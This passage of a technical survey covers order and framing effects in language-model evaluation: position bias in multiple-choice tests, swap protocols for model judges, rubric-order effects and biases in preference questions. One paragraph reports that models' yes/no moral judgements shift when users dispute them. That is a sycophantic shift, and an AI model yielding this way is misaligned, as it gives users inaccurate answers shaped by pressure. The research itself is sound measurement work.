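PriDe and the reversal product reduce the range by similar amounts, but PriDe hardly changes how often answers flip and mainly spreads the flipping answers more evenly over the letters. The reversal product makes answers more stable, which makes the ranking of models more reliable, but many of the newly stable answers are wrong. In nine out of ten of these cases, the new answer is the wrong option that the model already chose most often across the different orders.

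In two-stage answering, the model first answers the question without seeing the options, and a second prompt then asks a model to match that answer to one of them. The order of the options can still affect the matching step. If a program that compares texts does the matching instead, the result is independent of order, but Hanna and Feng found that accuracy then fell sharply. Much of the lost accuracy returned when the model could see the options while writing its answer, perhaps because its wording was then closer to that of the options.

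Another way to remove order is to show the model one option at a time and ask it to score each from 0 to 100. Hanna and Feng found that ties between scores decided whether the answer was right on 12.7% of MMLU questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 21.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model also cannot judge "all of the above" when it sees no other option. On 78 questions with such options, all four models in the study did 12 to 23 points worse than with the ordinary prompt.

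The same questions can distort a bias score that uses only the original order. In 41 of them, an option such as "all of the above" was the right answer, and in 37 of those 41 it was at "D". Removing these questions raised GPT-4.1 mini's one-option-at-a-time accuracy when the right answer was at "D" from 77.4% to 82.6%, so part of what looked like a bias against "D" came from the questions. Rotation puts every right answer at every letter, but it also puts "all of the above" first, where it makes little sense. It is best to rewrite such questions or leave them out.

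### Accuracy and order sensitivity can move apart

Across models, accuracy and stability go together. Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate over their 41 models and 12 tests. Part of this is arithmetic. Every flipping question has at least one wrong answer among its k answers, so with average accuracy A,

$$F \le k(1-A).$$

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. But the correlation was still −0.88 for four-option tests with accuracy of 75% or less, where this limit has no effect.

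A change in prompting that improves one does not necessarily improve the other. Hanna and Feng tested this on 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. With the ordinary prompt, flip rates on MMLU were 20.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and 54.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows, in percentage points, how two other ways of answering changed the MMLU results for three of the models.

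| Model and method | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | +7.3 | −7.2 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, two-stage | −0.3 | −7.6 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning first | +1.0 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-stage | −5.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | +6.5 | −1.5 | −4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-stage | +0.3 | −5.3 | +3.3 |

Two-stage answering made GPT-4.1 mini more stable without a clear change in accuracy. Reasoning made Llama more accurate, and its accuracy became nearly the same whichever letter held the right answer, but its flip rate of 53.3% was statistically indistinguishable from the rate without reasoning. Two-stage answering reduced Llama's flips but increased the differences in accuracy between letters. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, and neither method worked the same way for every model.

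Taking a majority vote across rotations, with the model reasoning before each answer, gave the highest accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. It is also one of the more compute-intensive methods, since the model writes out its reasoning for every rotation.

### When a test can detect position bias

If a model gets nearly everything right, a letter preference can only slightly change how often it picks each letter. Suppose a model has 98% accuracy on four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly over the letters. Even if it picks "A" every time it is wrong, its share of "A" answers rises only from 25% to 27%. At 80% accuracy, that share could reach 45%.

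In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) on questions from five MMLU subjects, with each question's answer options in every possible order, for a total of 24,000 prompts. Position bias was statistically detectable only at accuracies of roughly 60% to 95%. Tamba argues that when a test shows no bias above that range, the bias should be treated as unmeasurable rather than absent.

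The upper limit depends on the size of the test. If Tamba divided the prompts evenly, each combination of model and subject had only 50 questions, and a larger set would probably reveal smaller preferences. The lower limit is more doubtful. Tamba attributes it to a general drift from "A" to "D" in weak models that hides differences between subjects, but that drift is itself a position bias. Khan and colleagues measured a strong position bias in the smaller Qwen3 model with its parameters rounded to four bits, which had an accuracy of only 35.1%. To even out its letter counts, 53% of its answers would have had to move to another letter.

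*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) also finds more bias in weaker models, using multiple-choice questions about videos. Accuracy and preference for "A" had a rank correlation of −0.95 over ten set-ups, but this depended on the weakest model, and there was no such trend among the capable ones.

Recent commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt, which is a larger problem than order effects. Ok and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions with the answer options in four rotations, asked for a one-letter reply, and repeated the first rotation.

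| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Two calls disagree, same order | Two calls disagree, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna changed its answer on 16.8% of questions when given the same prompt again, so some of its apparently strong sensitivity to order may be random variation. Of the three models, only Luna was clearly affected more by reordering than by repetition. The researchers used a cautious test and found no letter preference in any of the models. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large open model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at that setting.

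Repeats would also have helped in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which shuffled the options once on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. After the shuffle, the frontier models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different results on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions. Small models gave different results on 25% to 30%, but their overall accuracy barely changed because gains and losses were about equal. The paper attributes this to randomness. But a model that is sensitive to order without favouring any letter would show the same pattern, and only a repeat in the original order could distinguish between the two explanations.

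### What each extra order buys

The cost depends mainly on how many orders each question needs.

| Orders per question | Prompts for 1,000 four-option questions | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| One random order, with right answers spread evenly over the letters | 1,000 | Accuracy without a systematic advantage from position, but no flip rate |
| One order and its reverse | 2,000 | A minimum for the flip rate, and the reversal product |
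| Four rotations | 4,000 | The flip rate over those orders, the exact split into two factors, and accuracy at each letter |
| All 24 orders | 24,000 | The full flip rate |

Testing only the four rotations of the answer options misses some flips. On the tests that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders, the average flip rate was 0.377 over the four rotations and 0.472 over all 24 orders. The ranking of the results by flip rate was almost the same either way (a correlation of 0.997), so four rotations are enough to compare models. They are not enough to establish that a particular question is stable, because about one in ten of the questions that were stable under rotation flipped in another balanced set of four orders.

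Flip rates are comparable only when they use the same definition and number of orders. Khan and colleagues count disagreements between pairs of orders, which gives a flip rate of 28% for their larger model. In the same data, 55% of questions had an answer that changed at least once across eight orders.

With a fixed number of prompts, changing the order is usually more useful than repeating the same order. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged pairs of answers. Its judgements agreed with human judgements 60.9% of the time when it judged each pair six times in the same order, and 62.5% of the time when it judged each pair three times in each order, at the same cost.

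People who run a model on their own computer can also reduce the resources each pass uses by storing the model's parameters in fewer bits. Khan and colleagues found that using fewer bits to make room for extra orders helps only up to a point. Four orders with 4-bit parameters used about the same resources as one order with 16-bit parameters, but gave lower accuracy for the smaller Qwen3 model (47.8% against 49.4%). With 6-bit parameters, accuracy did not fall, and each pass used 39% of the resources of a 16-bit pass. The researchers recommend using 6 bits and putting the saved resources toward running up to four orders, though they tested only two small models and a simple rounding method.

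### Error bars

The unit for error bars is the question, not the run. Like several versions of one pair, answers to the same question in different orders are not independent, so the tester should average over the orders first. If $\bar{a}_i$ is the share of orders in which the model gets question i right, and $\bar{a}$ is the mean over N questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar{a}_i-\bar{a})^2}.$$

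Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right in all four orders, 150 wrong in all four, and 100 right in two of the four. Its accuracy is 80%. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent gives a 95% margin of 1.2 points, but the formula gives 2.3. One order per question would have given 2.5. The extra 3,000 prompts made the accuracy figure only slightly more precise, while 3,000 new questions would have halved the margin. Extra orders are mainly useful for measuring or removing an order effect.

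Flip rates and letter spreads generally have no such simple formula, so Hanna and Feng use a bootstrap. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the orders of each question together, recalculate the measure, and repeat this 10,000 times. To compare two methods, the tester should use the same drawn questions for both. For claims about models in general, such as whether PriDe lowers flip rates, the unit is the model, so Ok and colleagues resample whole models.

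A report on a multiple-choice test should state:

- the exact prompt, and whether the letters moved with the options or stayed on their lines;
- whether the answer came from letter probabilities or written text, and how many replies were unusable;
- which orders the test used, and whether every option took every letter equally often;
- accuracy averaged over those orders, and accuracy for each letter that held the right answer;
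- the flip rate, and the letter shares among the flipping questions;
- how often the answer changed when the same prompt was repeated;
- the number of questions, with error bars calculated over questions.

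## Comparing two answers with a model as judge

Many tasks, such as summarising an article or replying to a customer, have no single right answer. To find out which of two systems does such a task better, developers often have a judge compare the systems' answers to the same requests. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

Under the swap protocol, the tester runs the judge twice on each pair of answers, once with system S's answer first and once with system T's answer first. The first answer is usually labeled "Assistant A" in both runs, so the tester has to convert each verdict back to a system before comparing the verdicts. Because the labels usually stay in position, what papers on judges call position bias usually includes any label bias.

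Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but that a judge may favour an answer because of its position. To counter this, they proposed judging each pair in both orders. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* that swapping the order of the answers can change the verdict.

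### Scoring the two verdicts

Suppose a judge that never declares a tie compares answers from S and T on 100 requests, seeing each pair in both orders. S wins in both orders on 50 pairs, and T wins in both on 20. The judge picks whichever answer comes first on 24 pairs and whichever comes second on 6. It chooses the same system in both orders on 70 pairs, so its position consistency is 70%. The tester can calculate a win rate for S from these verdicts in several ways.

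| Rule | Calculation | S's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the prompts with S first | 50 + 24 | 74% |
| Use only the prompts with S second | 50 + 6 | 56% |
| Average the two orders | (74 + 56) / 2 | 65% |
| Count inconsistent pairs as ties, worth half a win | 50 + 30/2 | 65% |
| Drop inconsistent pairs | 50 / 70 | 71.4% |

Using a single order means assuming that the judge has no position bias. Here that assumption moves the result by up to 9 points, and it could decide the winner between closer systems. If S and T each won 35 pairs in both orders and the other 30 pairs were judged as they are here, whichever system came first would win 59% of the pairs.

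Averaging the orders and counting inconsistent pairs as ties always give the same win rate, because each inconsistent pair contains one win for each system. Averaging assumes that the bias is about equally strong in both orders. Calling the pair a tie also implies that the judge is indifferent between the answers, which is harder to justify because the judge may have a real preference that its position bias outweighs. The same problem arises when models answer preference questions.

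Dropping the inconsistent pairs assumes that they would have split between S and T in the same proportion as the consistent ones, which would give S about 21 of the 30 instead of 15. But the answers in the inconsistent pairs are probably closer in quality. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that position bias depends significantly on the gap in quality between the two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found about three times as much inconsistency when all the answers came from one model as when they came from six models of different abilities. Dropping the close pairs exaggerates the stronger system's lead, so the 71.4% is probably too high.

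Like a flip rate, position consistency does not show which position a judge favours, so the tester should also report how many pairs the judge decided for the first answer and how many for the second. If the judge in the example favoured neither position, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur only about once in 700 tests.

As with extra orders in a multiple-choice test, a second verdict on the same pair adds less precision than a verdict on a new pair. In the example, the 95% margin for S's win rate is 7.7 points, compared with 6.6 for 200 verdicts on 200 different pairs. A tester who has plenty of requests and wants only the win rate can therefore judge each pair once, in random order, instead of swapping. Swapping is necessary to measure position consistency and to learn which verdicts depend on order.

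### An order term in the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank systems from paired comparisons, gives each system a quality score. The log-odds that one system beats another equal the difference between their scores. Davidson and Beaver extended the model in 1977 to include an effect of order. In one form of this extension,

$$\text{log-odds(first answer wins)} = q_{\text{first}} - q_{\text{second}} + \gamma,$$

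where q is a system's quality score and γ is the advantage of coming first. A negative γ means that the judge favours the second answer.

Let d be the quality difference between S and T. The two win rates in the example give one equation each:

$$d + \gamma = \log\frac{0.74}{0.26} = 1.046, \qquad d - \gamma = \log\frac{0.56}{0.44} = 0.241.$$

Half their sum is d, about 0.64, and half their difference is γ, about 0.40. Without the order effect, S would win 65.6% of the time. Between two equally good answers, the first would win about 60% of the time.

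The 65.6% is slightly higher than the 65% from averaging, and this gap grows with the bias. If d stayed at 0.64 but γ were 3, S would win 97% of the time when shown first and 9% when shown second. The average would be 53%, although the quality difference still corresponds to 65.6%. Averaging identifies the better system, but a strong position bias makes the two systems look almost equal. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to estimate the order effect explicitly instead of fitting a Bradley–Terry model to averaged verdicts.

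The calculation above treats all 100 pairs as having the same quality difference. If they did, and the two verdicts on each pair were independent, S would win both with probability 0.74 × 0.56 = 0.41 and T with probability 0.26 × 0.44 = 0.11. Position consistency would then be about 53%, but it is 70%. The pairs must therefore differ, with S's answer clearly better on some requests and T's on others.

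The inconsistent pairs give an estimate of γ that allows for this. For any one pair, still assuming independent verdicts,

$$\frac{P(\text{first answer wins both times})}{P(\text{second answer wins both times})} = \frac{e^{d+\gamma}}{e^{d-\gamma}} = e^{2\gamma}.$$

The quality difference cancels, so the ratio is the same for every pair. In the example the ratio is 24/6 = 4, so γ is half the natural logarithm of 4, or 0.69. With this γ, the answer shown first would win two times out of three when both answers are equally good. The earlier estimate of 0.40 is lower because order hardly matters for pairs where one answer is clearly better.

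A tester who uses only one order cannot separate d from γ. If S always came first, the tester would know only that d and γ add up to 1.05. S could be much better than T, or the two could be equally good and the judge strongly biased.

### Several judges at once

A tester who uses several judges needs a separate order term for each, because the judges' order biases can differ in strength and direction. Cai and colleagues give each judge its own order term and its own quality scores for the systems. They then look for a ranking that the judges share, though each judge may follow it more or less closely, and for patterns in how the judges disagree.

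They also work out which sets of comparisons are enough to estimate the order term. One pair of systems judged in both orders is enough, as long as the comparisons link all the systems. Sometimes no swap is necessary. For example, if X comes first against Y, Y comes first against Z, and Z comes first against X, adding the three log-odds cancels the quality scores and leaves 3γ. This works only if one score per system describes the judge's preferences. If the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X regardless of order, the method wrongly counts this cycle as position bias.

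By contrast, if a new system always comes first and the older systems it faces are never compared with each other, the verdicts give no information about γ, because raising the new system's score and lowering γ by the same amount fits them equally well. A developer can easily adopt this design by accident, for example by comparing each new version of a product with a fixed set of rivals.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on answers from three existing sets of human comparisons, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The estimated order terms varied considerably in size, and some judges favoured the first answer while others favoured the second. To test the method, they kept only 5% of the swapped prompts for the five judges whose verdicts changed most often, so nearly every pair was in one order. They also added eight artificial judges that chose the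 first answer 90% of the time. The version with order terms still predicted human preferences about as well as before, while versions that ignored order got worse.

The method assumes that a judge's bias is equally strong on every pair of systems. In a simulation where the bias varied between pairs, the rank correlation between the estimated and true scores fell from 0.978 to as low as 0.932, so moderate variation does limited harm.

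A judge can still disagree with people after its position bias is removed, so Cai and colleagues use a smaller set of human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared ranking, and rely more on the human data when the two conflict.

### Keeping ties and individual pairs

Cai and colleagues discard ties, which made up 6.6% of the verdicts on their largest dataset and 11.1% on their smallest. They acknowledge that this can lose information about position, because a judge may declare ties more often in one order than in the other. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, keep ties in the model. When answer A comes first, a judge chooses A, a tie or B with probabilities in the proportion

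$$e^{\theta+\beta} : e^{\tau} : e^{-\theta-\beta}.$$

Here θ measures how much better A is, τ how likely a tie is, and β the judge's preference for the first answer. The sign of β reverses when B comes first. The log-odds of A against B are therefore 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B does, so γ is 2β. θ and τ vary between pairs of answers, but β is the same for every pair a given judge compares.

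Allowing ties matters because forced choices don't show how close the answers are. A judge that considers a pair tied 90% of the time and otherwise favours each answer equally produces the same forced choices as one that never declares a tie and picks each answer half the time.

BayesJudge also includes human raters, each with a table of how often they report one verdict when another is correct. It updates its estimates after each pair and gives a probability for each of the three outcomes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a dataset with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Adding the order term raised the typical probability that the model gave to unseen verdicts by about 14%.

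With GPT-4o-mini as judge, combining its verdicts with human ratings improved predictions of experts' verdicts but worsened predictions of crowdworkers' verdicts. BayesJudge correctly predicted a withheld expert's verdict 65.3% of the time, compared with 43.7% from human ratings alone. For crowdworkers, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 42.3%. So even after correcting for order, evaluators must still decide whose preferences the final ranking should represent.

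### How often verdicts change

Feng and colleagues showed three small models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdicts for the two orders differed in 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The judges could declare ties, and a win in one order and a tie in the other counted as a difference, so these figures are not comparable with those for judges that must pick a winner. The figures include randomness in the judges' verdicts as well as any effect of order.

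Randomness alone cannot explain Llama's result. If order had no effect, a judge that picked one of the three outcomes at random would give matching verdicts a third of the time, and any real preference would make them match more often. Inconsistency would therefore be at most 66.7%, plus about 3 points of sampling error. The other two models are below this limit, so showing how much of their inconsistency comes from order would require repeating the prompts in the same order.

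These measurements were used to justify a larger test suite, SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. It compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. On its harder half, where one model wrote all six answers, even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of pairs. Human judges were inconsistent on 33.2% of pairs for complex tasks, so 100% consistency is not a realistic standard for close answers. Asking the judge to write its own criteria before judging reduced inconsistency by 16.1%.

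Zhang and colleagues also report the direction of the bias. They gave three models pairs of SummEval summaries in both orders, with randomness set to the minimum. The table shows only the pairs on which the two verdicts differed. The last column applies the ratio formula above to the counts, with β equal to half of γ.

| Judge | Pairs with different verdicts | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Other changes | Published β | β from the counts |
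|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 | −1.67 |

Zhang and colleagues express these counts as percentages of the pairs on which the verdict changed when the answers were swapped. GPT-4o-mini chose the second answer both times on 83.0% of those pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 87.4%, which makes them look about equally biased. If the counts cover all 1,000 pairs of the main experiment, the shares of all pairs are 27.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 79.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for DeepSeek. Claude Haiku 4.5 would then have given the same verdict in both orders on fewer than one pair in ten.

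The exact value for Claude Haiku 4.5 is uncertain. The estimate from the counts depends on a single pair for which the model chose the first answer both times. BayesJudge uses approximations, and in a simulation it estimated a β of 1.40 for a judge whose β Zhang and colleagues had set to 2. But with either value in the table, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries at least 96% of the time, ignoring ties.

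Label bias could explain some or all of this, since the prompt always called the second summary "Assistant B" and asked for a single letter. The result also comes from one prompt and one task, and a judge that explains its reasoning before choosing might behave differently.

### Order effects with only one answer

A judge that scores each answer separately cannot favour the first of two answers, but its prompt may still contain another list whose order matters. The prompt often includes a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5, which makes scoring a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of these descriptions affects the score.

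Six open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download, scored every answer in four datasets under ten orders of the rubric's scores: the five rotations of the list and the five rotations of its reverse. Every score appears twice in each position, so a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

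The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a single prompt asked for separate scores on criteria such as coherence and fluency, a criterion's average score depended on its place in the list for 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. The largest difference was 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Rotating the score descriptions does not remove this effect, so a prompt that lists both criteria and score descriptions needs both lists reordered.

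These shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each request, once with scores averaged over the ten orders and once with scores from a single fixed order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of requests, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may come from ties, because scores from a fixed order tend to be whole numbers and often tie, while averages over ten orders rarely do.

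Averaging scores over different rubric orders brought them significantly closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as exactly balanced ones, so a tester can shuffle the rubric a few times and average the scores.

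### Telling the judge to ignore order

Adding an instruction such as "do not let the order of the answers influence you" makes the prompt only slightly longer, while judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of prompts. Xu and colleagues tested a similar instruction, which told judges to ignore the order of the score options. The position bias kept 99% of its original strength and was statistically significant in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Asking for a step-by-step check reduced its strength to 92%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, was the most effective change and reduced it to 66%.

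This experiment used rubrics for a single answer, and an instruction might work better when a judge compares two. The only way to check is to swap the answers and judge them again, because a judge can give a plausible verdict and reasons based on the answers' quality whether or not it follows the instruction. An instruction might also overcorrect, for example by turning a preference for the first answer into a preference for the second, and the win rate from a single order would not reveal this.

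Swapping the answers measures order bias whether or not the judge follows instructions, and averaging the results from the two orders removes the advantage either system would get from always coming first. The swap is also useful for judges trained to be consistent, since that training may not carry over to a new prompt or task. Testers can still add an instruction to ignore order, as long as they run the swap with that instruction in the prompt.

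## Defaults, actions and comparison wording in preference questions

Preference questions, such as whether a model would rather receive a car or $3,000, have no answer key, whereas developers can check a judge's verdicts against human ratings. A model that always takes the option printed first, or always keeps whatever the question calls the current arrangement, can therefore seem to value what it chose. To distinguish such a habit from a preference, researchers have to change one feature of the question at a time and see whether the choice changes.

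### The option called current

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including status quo bias (favouring whatever is already in place), with 1,000 tests for each. Every status quo test describes a management decision between two options and labels one of them the status quo. A second version labels the other option instead.

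The model answers on a seven-point scale. Suppose 1 is a strong preference for supplier X and 7 a strong preference for supplier Y. If a<sub>X</sub> is the answer when X is the current supplier and a<sub>Y</sub> the answer when Y is, the bias score is

$$\frac{a_Y - a_X}{\max(a_X, a_Y)}.$$

A model that answers 6 both times scores 0, because it prefers Y whichever supplier is current. If it answers 6 when Y is current and 3 when X is, it scores 0.5, and the opposite pattern scores −0.5. An answer counts as biased only if it changes with which supplier is called current. The size of the score is less reliable than its sign, since a one-point shift scores 0.5 from 1 to 2 but only 0.14 from 6 to 7.

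Most of the 30 biases appeared in the same direction as in people, but status quo bias was one of two exceptions. Its average score was strongly negative, so the models tended to favour the option that was not current. The models may prefer change itself, or they might infer that a manager who is considering a change has some reason to be dissatisfied. The test cannot distinguish these explanations. As with the retooling costs earlier, being influenced by which option is called current is an error only if that name carries no relevant information.

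Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, which keeps position bias from systematically favouring the current option. They do not report results for the two orders separately. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time on a set of opinion questions, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. A status quo test that always listed the current option first could therefore have measured mostly position bias.

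Huang and colleagues also reran tests from Malberg's set on the three models, and the answers shifted by −4.3, −7.7 and −2.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These figures combine status quo bias with three other biases, including anchoring on an irrelevant number, so they neither confirm nor contradict the preference for change.

### Harm by action and harm by inaction

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction. A model with this bias might advise a patient to go through with an operation that is already scheduled but advise against scheduling the same operation. One question is not enough to detect the bias, because a model that advises against scheduling the operation might also advise cancelling it if it were already scheduled.

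Researchers ask about the same two outcomes twice, changing which one happens if nobody acts. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used 13 such pairs in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* and found a stronger omission bias in models than in people.

Lee and colleagues built a larger benchmark, OMIT, with 218 pairs. They had a model rewrite ambiguous moral dilemmas in two versions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in pain. In the first version, a friend who can kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. A driver who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then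 "no", while one who wants the deer to live should answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times favours inaction whatever the outcome, and answering "yes" both times favours action.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
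| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model answered "no" to both questions less often. Gemini-2.0-Flash did this least often of all, but it often answered "yes" to both, so a model with a low rate of omission bias can still be affected by the framing.

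These rates are for unusually difficult dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each dilemma from five philosophical positions, such as utilitarianism, and kept only pairs on which at least two positions consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models said "no" twice on about 30% of these pairs, but on 17% of a random sample from the full set of 657.

#### A habit of saying "no"

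Inaction is always the "no" answer in OMIT, so a model that tends to say "no" produces the same result as one that prefers inaction. Adding two questions in which "yes" means inaction would distinguish the two models. The table shows how three invented models would answer all four questions about the deer.

| If nobody acts | Question | Wants the deer's suffering to end | Prefers inaction | Always says "no" |
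|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deer suffers | Will you have your friend kill it? | Yes | No | No |
| The deer suffers | Will you keep your friend waiting? | No | Yes | No |
| The deer dies | Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| The deer dies | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

OMIT includes only the questions about having the friend kill the deer and about stopping the friend. The model that prefers inaction and the model that always says "no" answer these questions identically.

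Such a habit could partly explain the published figures. Gemma-3-12B answered "no" to 77% of the questions. A model that answered "no" at random 77% of the time would answer "no" to both questions in 59% of the pairs and choose the same outcome in 35%, close to Gemma's 55% and 44%. But a fixed habit cannot fully explain the results, because the models were more likely to answer "no" to both questions on the dilemmas that divided the philosophical positions. They may answer "no" mainly when they are uncertain.

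Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measure this habit directly. They asked eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to judge short moral stories, using both "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?" A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these questions, so they define the bias as

$$\beta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong?}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{acceptable?}) - 1.$$

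If a model says "yes" 30% of the time to the first wording and 50% to the second, β is −0.2, which means the model says "no" too often. When users disputed the models' yes/no answers, those answers shifted towards "no", so a "no" after such a challenge may not reflect a change of moral judgement.

Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt. Having a model reason step by step, or state a moral principle before answering, lowered the average rate of double "no" answers and raised the rate of consistent ones. But both changes produced more double "yes" answers. Asking the model to argue against its first answer, or to imagine the opposite version of the dilemma, made double "no" answers more common. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model leans towards inaction, it uses the extra reasoning to justify that choice.

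### "More", "less" and "equal"

A preference question may ask whether one option is more or less attractive than another, and the comparative word may influence the answer. This influence is easier to measure on questions with a known answer. For *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 problems in which two people each spend time or money, or do something else that can be added up. The model must work out both totals and answer whether the second person's is more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Each problem has 14 versions, which vary the comparative word, whether it appears in a question or in a remark about one person's habits, and whether that question or remark comes before or after the problem.

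The error rate towards "more" is

$$\frac{\text{number of wrong "more" answers}}{\text{number of problems whose answer is not "more"}},$$

and the rates for "less" and "equal" work the same way. "More" is correct in 87 of the 300 problems, so a model has 213 chances to say it wrongly.

Models' errors were skewed even when the wording was neutral. When neutral wording came before the problem, models wrongly answered "more" in 26% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) to 93% (Qwen2.5-3B) of the possible cases. Adding the word "more" raised this rate for most models, and adding "less" made wrong "less" answers more common. Models rarely answered "equal" by mistake under neutral wording, but adding the word "equal" raised that error rate to as much as 94%. The choice of word generally mattered more than its position in the prompt.

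Sonnet 3.7 was an exception. A remark that one person often spends less, placed before the problem, raised its wrong "more" answers from 26% to 51%. Testers therefore cannot assume that a word in the prompt always makes a model more likely to answer with that word.

Some of these errors may come from confusing who is being compared with whom, not from the word itself. The answer key compares the second person with the first, but the direct questions include wordings such as "Did Person A spend more...", in which the first person is the subject. If A spent $10 and B spent $6, "more" correctly answers the question as worded but is counted as a wrong "more" answer. When Shafiei and colleagues asked models to reason and then give the answer in a fixed format, some models did the sums correctly but described A relative to B.

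Swapping the roles makes no difference when the totals are equal, so the 94 problems with equal totals could distinguish role confusion from an effect of wording. Role confusion also can't explain the shift towards "equal", which makes that result the clearest evidence that wording has an effect.

Letting the models reason freely before answering reduced most error rates to below 30%, but the comparison words still had some influence. It is unknown whether these words affect preferences as strongly as they affect sums. A tester can check for an effect on preferences by asking both "Is X more attractive than Y?" and "Is X less attractive than Y?" Keeping X as the subject of both questions avoids adding the direction effect that surveys have found in people.

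### Whether "A" in both orders means indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The states came from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the answers, and fitted a model that gives every outcome a typical utility μ and a variance v. If d is the difference between the typical utilities of x and y, the model's formula is

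$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = v_x + v_y.$$

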